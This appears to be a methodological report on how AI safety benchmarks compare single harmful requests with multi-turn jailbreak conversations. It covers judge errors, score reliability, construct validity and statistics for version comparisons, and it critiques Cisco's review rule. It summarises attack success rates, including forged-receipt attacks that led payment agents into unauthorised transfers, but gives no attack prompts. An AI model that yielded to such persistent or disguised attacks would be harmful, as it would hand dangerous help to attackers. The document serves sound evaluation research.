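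The last row can't show what would have happened next, because the attacking model often refused to take part. Claude declined to write 7.9 per cent of the messages for the second turn, 32.2 per cent for the third and 53.9 per cent for the fourth. The software didn't detect these refusals and sent them to the tested model as user messages. A polite refusal is easy to answer safely, so the fall after the second turn is weak evidence about Claude's resistance.

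Sheoran and Hao treat the second turn as valid, but 37 of its 466 messages were refusals too. If all 37 received safe replies, the unsafe rate for the 429 real attacks was about 54 per cent. GPT-4o-mini never refused in 1,398 attempts, so refusals don't affect the 19-fold gap.

Two weaknesses in the scoring apply to all four rows. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received only the current message and reply, so it might miss a danger that depends on earlier turns. It also wrote most of the live attacks, and Sheoran and Hao acknowledge that it may have been lenient towards its own material.

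Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 32 per cent on single requests to 4 per cent in conversation in the medical test, but rose from below 4 per cent to 13 per cent in Cisco's study. A model that becomes safer in conversation on one benchmark may therefore become less safe on another, so a ranking by the size or direction of the change would apply only to the benchmark that produced it.

### What a changed order can mean

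If two benchmarks put models in different orders, they may be measuring different properties, using different content, or giving noisy results.

Noise lowers the correlation even if both forms measure exactly the same thing. A tester can find out how much by splitting the single requests into two random halves, ranking the models on each and calculating the correlation, then doing the same with the conversations. These correlations, adjusted for the halves being shorter than the full sets, are called reliabilities. The correlation to expect between the two forms is roughly

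observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of single requests × reliability of conversations)

If the reliabilities were 0.95 for the single requests and 0.75 for the smaller set of conversations, two forms that measured the same property would correlate at only about 0.84. A correlation of 0.73 would then be fairly close to full agreement, but a reader can't tell without knowing the reliabilities.

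*TAF-MED* (2026), which tests how models respond to users who say they intend to treat themselves, ranks models by their unsafe rate at the first turn and by the any-turn rule, then compares the two rankings. A conversation with an unsafe first reply counts as a failure in both, so the rankings would agree to some extent even if the later turns were random, and this overlap can hide a disagreement. *TAF-MED* also ranks models by how often they give an unsafe reply after a safe first one. This removes the overlap, but it tests each model on a different set of conversations, and a model that often fails at the first turn is judged only on those where it started well. *TAF-MED* advises against reading any of these rankings as "definitive league tables".

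A benchmark's content can change how models rank if a few items account for most of the difference between single-turn and multi-turn results. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether AI agents that can make payments will make unauthorized ones. At its middle levels of difficulty, unauthorized transfers rose from 10 in about 36,600 single-turn tests to 130 in about 34,900 multi-turn tests, roughly a 14-fold increase in the rate. But 112 of the 130 came from one category of attack, which used forged receipts. Without that category, the rate only doubled, from 9 cases to 18. If one model was vulnerable to forged receipts and another wasn't, their multi-turn ranking would depend mostly on how many forged receipts the benchmark contained.

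Cisco's results seem to depend less on one technique. All five strategies that Cisco analysed had a high success rate against the non-reasoning version of Grok. Averaged over all the models, each strategy succeeded between 20 and 30 per cent of the time, so changing their mix would probably not move Grok far from last place. The mix could still decide the order of models that are closer together.

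A study has to keep the content the same to show that the two forms measure different properties. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks on older models as single prompts and as conversations. The averages were close, at 21.0 and 24.1 per cent, but the effect differed between models. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus in at least one form, 41.7 per cent worked only in conversation and 8.3 per cent only as a single prompt. Of those that succeeded against GPT-3.5, none worked only in conversation and 33.3 per cent worked only as a single prompt.

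Moving from single prompts to conversations therefore increased successful attacks on Claude by more than half and reduced those on GPT-3.5 by a third. If the two models had started with similar rates, this change in format would have given them clearly different rates, even with the same content. But all of these percentages are multiples of a twelfth, so they may come from very few attacks.

Zheng and colleagues also kept the queries the same in their study of wrongly refused requests. The rankings of their 14 models still differed substantially between first replies, single messages with an explanation, and whole conversations. Some of those differences could come from the number of replies, which varied across the three.

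These studies and the medical test suggest that resisting one harmful request and resisting a persistent user are partly separate abilities. A matched comparison on many models, repeated with new wording, would be more convincing evidence. If the same models changed rank between single requests and conversations both times, noise and the choice of prompts would be unlikely explanations.

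## What can a score from either form show about a model's safety?

Models can rank differently on single requests than on conversations, so a reader of either score has to ask what it is evidence of. Researchers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score measures what its publishers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

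A precise measurement can have no construct validity. As a deliberately absurd example, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Judges would agree on every label, but the resulting rate would be unrelated to safety.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured its intended property, and 16.0 per cent used error margins or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined the property, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". The exact percentages are uncertain because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. Most of the benchmarks don't concern safety, but NIST, the US agency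 for measurement standards, likewise says that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate comparable quantities ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must accurately measure its own quantity ("measurement validity"). As an analogy, they describe a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. That comparison would be useless even if both figures were accurate.

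To check whether the claim "this model is less safe in conversation" is conceptually coherent, a tester has to write down what the single-request and conversation rates each estimate. This means specifying what counts as unsafe, which harmful goals the test covers, and under what conditions the attempts take place.

To compare scores from single requests and conversations, the definition of unsafe has to be the same for both. If a partial answer counts as a failure in conversation but only full compliance counts as one on single requests, the model can look worse in conversation without behaving any differently. The goals also have to match, which they don't in Cisco's study.

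The number of attempts is harder to settle because the claim could mean two things. If it means that each reply is riskier in conversation, both forms need the same number of chances to fail. If it means that a whole conversation is more likely to go wrong than a single exchange, the extra replies are part of the claim, and a tester has no reason to remove them. A model with the same independent chance of failing at every turn is less safe in conversation only in the second sense.

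Whether a score is a valid measure of safety depends partly on the test items. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published benchmark. They found only one where a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If a benchmark's single requests include many items like these while its conversations involve serious harms, the two rates measure different things even if both are labeled "unsafe".

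The judge also has to work equally well on both forms. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured success rates change with the length of the model's output, plausibly because the judge's error rate changes too. Conversations give a judge more text to assess, so its error rate could easily change there as well.

Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5 per cent in both forms, and the judge catches 90 per cent of unsafe cases in both. It wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe single requests but 8 per cent of safe conversations. The measured rates are then about 5.5 and 12.1 per cent, so the model appears to be more than twice as unsafe in conversation. A tester who has checked the judge against human labels in each form can correct for this:

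true rate ≈ (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the conversations, the correction gives (12.1 − 8) ÷ (90 − 8), or 5 per cent. Its accuracy depends on the estimates of the judge's errors, which are uncertain when they come from a small set of human labels.

Of the studies described so far, the medical test by Sheoran and Hao comes closest to meeting both conditions, because it starts from the same requests and scores each turn separately. It supports the claim that GPT-4.1-mini becomes less safe when that particular attacker keeps pushing, although the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the judge had a limited view of the conversation. Cisco's comparison doesn't meet the conditions, so the claim remains unproven for the models it tested.

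### Three claims that need different tests

Developers and buyers use safety scores to support several claims, and the best test for one can be a poor test for another.

| Claim | Test items | Source of the user messages | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users rarely get unsafe replies | Single requests and conversations in the proportions of real use | A representative sample of users | Share of replies, conversations or users affected, with the unit stated |
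| The model resists a persistent attacker | Harmful goals, pursued in either form | Skilled people or strong attacking models that can adapt and start again | Share of goals reached within a stated budget |
| A new version is safer than the old one | The same items for both versions | Fixed in advance | Difference between the versions on each item, with the same judge |

#### Ordinary users

Attack benchmarks can't show how often ordinary users will get unsafe replies. Cisco warns that its attack success rates don't estimate how common failures are in the real world. A rate of 20 per cent, for example, doesn't mean that one user in five will get an unsafe reply.

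Logs of real conversations are a better source. OpenAI's method of having an unreleased model continue logged conversations comes close to what the claim requires, though the earlier replies come from an older model. Field tests avoid that problem because people can respond to the model being tested. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot that included field testing and used labelled dialogues and tester questionnaires.

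A tester also needs to know how long real conversations are. The overall failure rate is a weighted average:

rate per conversation = sum over all lengths of (share of conversations with that length × failure rate at that length)

Suppose a model fails in 0.2 per cent of one-turn conversations, 1 per cent of three-turn conversations and 6 per cent of ten-turn conversations. If 70 per cent of real conversations have one turn, 20 per cent have three and 10 per cent have ten, the overall failure rate is 0.94 per cent. If 78 per cent have one turn, 20 per cent have three and 2 per cent have ten, the rate is 0.48 per cent. A benchmark made up entirely of ten-turn conversations would give 6 per cent in both cases.

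Public figures for the share of chatbot conversations at each length in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The companies that run chatbots usually can't share their logs, but they could publish the distribution of conversation lengths, which would reveal very little about any user. Benchmark makers choose the lengths of their test conversations, so those lengths can't replace the missing data. A tester without access to logs can publish the failure rate at each length, so that a company can weight the rates by how often its own users' conversations reach that length.

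#### Persistent attackers

Someone trying to get harmful information may need only one success, so a low average over many replies is little reassurance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using averages to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

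A useful measure of resistance is the share of harmful goals an attacker reaches with a given number of messages, fresh starts and hours of work. The attacker should also be free to use single requests. Attackers succeeded more easily with rewritten single requests than with conversations in the MUSE tests, and more easily with single requests against Amazon's Nova models in Cisco's study. A test that allowed only conversations would have missed this.

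A successful attack is more informative than a failed one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often use attacks as an "existence proof" that a model can produce some kind of harm. This requires only one verified example, not a rate. The US Government Accountability Office's four tests provide this kind of evidence. Failed attacks show only that the model withstood those attackers, and better attackers might succeed.

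#### New versions

To find out whether a new version is safer, a tester needs to change only the model. Single requests make this easy, and replayed conversations also work if both versions receive the same history. Live conversations work less well because the attacker's messages change with the model's replies.

Using the same items also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an old version fails 50 of 1,000 independent requests and a new one fails 35. The improvement is 1.5 percentage points. If the tester treats the two results as unrelated, the 95 per cent margin is about 1.8 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. But suppose that 25 requests defeated both versions, 25 defeated only the old one and 10 defeated only the new one. The standard error of the difference is then

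SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

where b and c are the numbers of requests that defeated only the old and only the new version, and n is the total. With b = 25 and c = 10, the margin is 1.96 × SE, or about 1.2 points, so chance is a less likely explanation. The 25 requests that defeated both versions contribute nothing to the difference, and pairing the results removes the uncertainty they would otherwise add.

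The tester then has to decide how widely the improvement is supposed to apply. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second need a wider error margin because they also have to account for which questions are in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without a clear difference on the wider population. The margins in the example are for the wider population. Even that population contains only questions like those in the benchmark, so a clear improvement on single requests may not carry over to conversations.

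Sometimes a model improves only on the published test items. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale says models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. He says Scale holds out the data in DualChem, its new set of 600 chemistry questions, for that reason. The same precaution makes sense for conversation items, which are harder to replace once models have learned them.

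Cisco recommends considering a delay to a new version if the success rate rises by more than 3 points for any of the three most effective single-request techniques or any of the three weakest types of content. It chose 3 points because that exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-request rate, which was 2.11 points. But that margin applies to all 2,006 requests, and each technique accounts for only some of them. If a technique had 200 requests and a success rate of 27 per cent, the margin would be about 6 points for each version, so a change of 3 points could easily be noise.

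### Which form should be the standard?

Cisco argues that conversation tests matter mainly because conversation "is where attackers operate". Real attackers rephrase refused requests, split up tasks and escalate gradually, so a test that ends after one reply leaves out much of what they do.

A point about measuring capabilities in the International Network's guide supports this argument. The guide recommends scoring all models the same way, but not necessarily giving them all the same prompts. A prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what the model could do with a better one. Similarly, a fixed attack that fails shows little about whether the model would resist an attack designed for it.

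This is a strong argument for letting attackers adapt, but a weaker one for testing with conversations, because an attacker can also adapt by opening a new chat and sending a better single request. A standard based on persistence should therefore specify the attacker's total budget and allow both forms.

The argument for single requests is that they give testers control, since every model gets the same input and no simulated user affects the result. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that under NIST's draft guidance, automated benchmarks are most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less suitable for tasks that are dynamic or involve people. Live attacks are dynamic, so this distinction favours single requests for automated testing, though Smith doesn't mention a comparison between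 the two forms.

A controlled test doesn't necessarily measure what it is meant to measure, as the "hibiscus" example shows. A 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues, cited by Cisco, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability. These benchmarks included tests with fixed attacks, but results from tests with changing attacks were less closely related to capability. A model may therefore score better on fixed requests because it is more capable, rather than because of better safety work. The improvement is real either way for a user who sends similar requests, but it may not help against an attacker who adapts.

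Single requests are therefore better for tracking versions of a model, because it is hard to show with live attacks alone that a small improvement is real. Live attacks are necessary for any claim that the model resists determined people. A single-request score is not good evidence for that claim, however low the rate.

### Cisco's 15-point rule

Cisco does not show how it arrived at the 15-point gap that would trigger its proposed manual review before deployment. The rule would still alert a buyer to Gemini 3 Pro, which did far worse in conversations than on single requests, and a review is a small burden compared with the harm of deploying an unsafe model.

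However, the size of a gap doesn't show how safe a model is. The rule selects Nova 2 Lite for review because its failure rate was much higher on single requests than in conversation, where it had the lowest rate in the study. It doesn't select Claude Opus 4.6, which failed about twice as often in conversation. A model that failed 60 per cent of the time in both forms would also avoid review.

A different choice of prompts could also change which models the rule selects. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 18.8 points, which triggers a review. If Cisco had chosen harder single requests and the model had failed 9 per cent of them instead of 4.7 per cent, this worse result would have narrowed the gap to 14.5 points, too small to trigger a review.

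Random error alone could have the same effect. The table shows 95 per cent intervals for the gaps of two models near the threshold, first with Cisco's assumption that all attacks are independent, then with each conversation counted as one observation.

| Model | Gap (points) | Interval with independent attacks | Interval with one observation per conversation | Selected for review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
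| GPT-5.2 | 18.8 | 14.8 to 22.7 | 10 to 27 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6 | 9.1 to 16.0 | 5 to 20 | No |

All four intervals include 15, so the data don't clearly put either model on one side of the threshold.

A buyer would do better to set separate limits for the failure rates on single requests and on conversations, based on how people will use the model, and to review the model if the upper end of either rate's error margin exceeds its limit. The stricter limit might need to be on conversations for a chat assistant, and on single requests for a tool that answers one request at a time. In a matched comparison, the gap between the two rates can still help with diagnosis by showing that something about the conversation affects the model.

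### What a report needs to state

Readers need seven pieces of information to interpret a published count of failures. The table compares them with the International Network's July 2026 guide and Bean and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers.

| Information | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit: reply, conversation, goal or user | Partly: document the metric | Partly: explain the choice of metric |
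| Rule for combining the turns | Partly: document how repeated runs of an item combine | Not specified |
| Turn limit | Only as part of the general settings | Not specified |
| Number of attempts and fresh starts | Partly: document the number of trials per item | Not specified |
| Judge accuracy for each form | Partly: check the judge against people on a representative sample | Partly: validate automated processing of outputs |
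| Separate rates for the two forms | Partly: measure components separately or avoid mixing up their effects | Partly: measure components separately |
| Error margins that allow for related turns | Partly: report error margins | Partly: report error margins |

Neither document mentions clustered errors, so a tester could follow both and still treat five turns of one conversation as five independent observations. The International Network defines multi-turn evaluations in its glossary but doesn't explain how to count turns. Its guide mainly covers capability tests. It excludes the interpretation of results and attack tests, including automated tests of refusals. Safety testers can use the guide's recommendations, but the network didn't write them for safety benchmarks.

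NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is also voluntary, and the agency invited comments on it until the end of March 2026. According to Smith, NIST asks evaluators to state what they are measuring and how they will use the results, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. Cisco points out that NIST's risk management framework and the EU's AI Act call for adversarial or robustness testing but don't specify whether to use single requests or conversations.

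Chouldechova and colleagues come closest to asking for the judge's accuracy in each form. They recommend reporting it separately for each tested model and each attack method, which would usually give separate figures for single requests and attacks in conversation.

All seven items fit into a short statement. For the invented benchmark of 400 single requests and 100 five-turn conversations, with a different goal for every conversation, a developer could write:

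- **Single requests:** 20 of 400 failed (5 per cent, ± 2 points), with one attempt each.
- **Conversations:** 30 of 100 failed under the any-turn rule (30 per cent, ± 9 points), with a limit of five turns and no fresh starts.
- **Replies within the conversations:** 45 of 500 were unsafe (9 per cent, ± 3 points, allowing for related turns).
- **Judge:** its true-positive and false-positive rates against human labels, given separately for single requests, whole conversations and individual replies.
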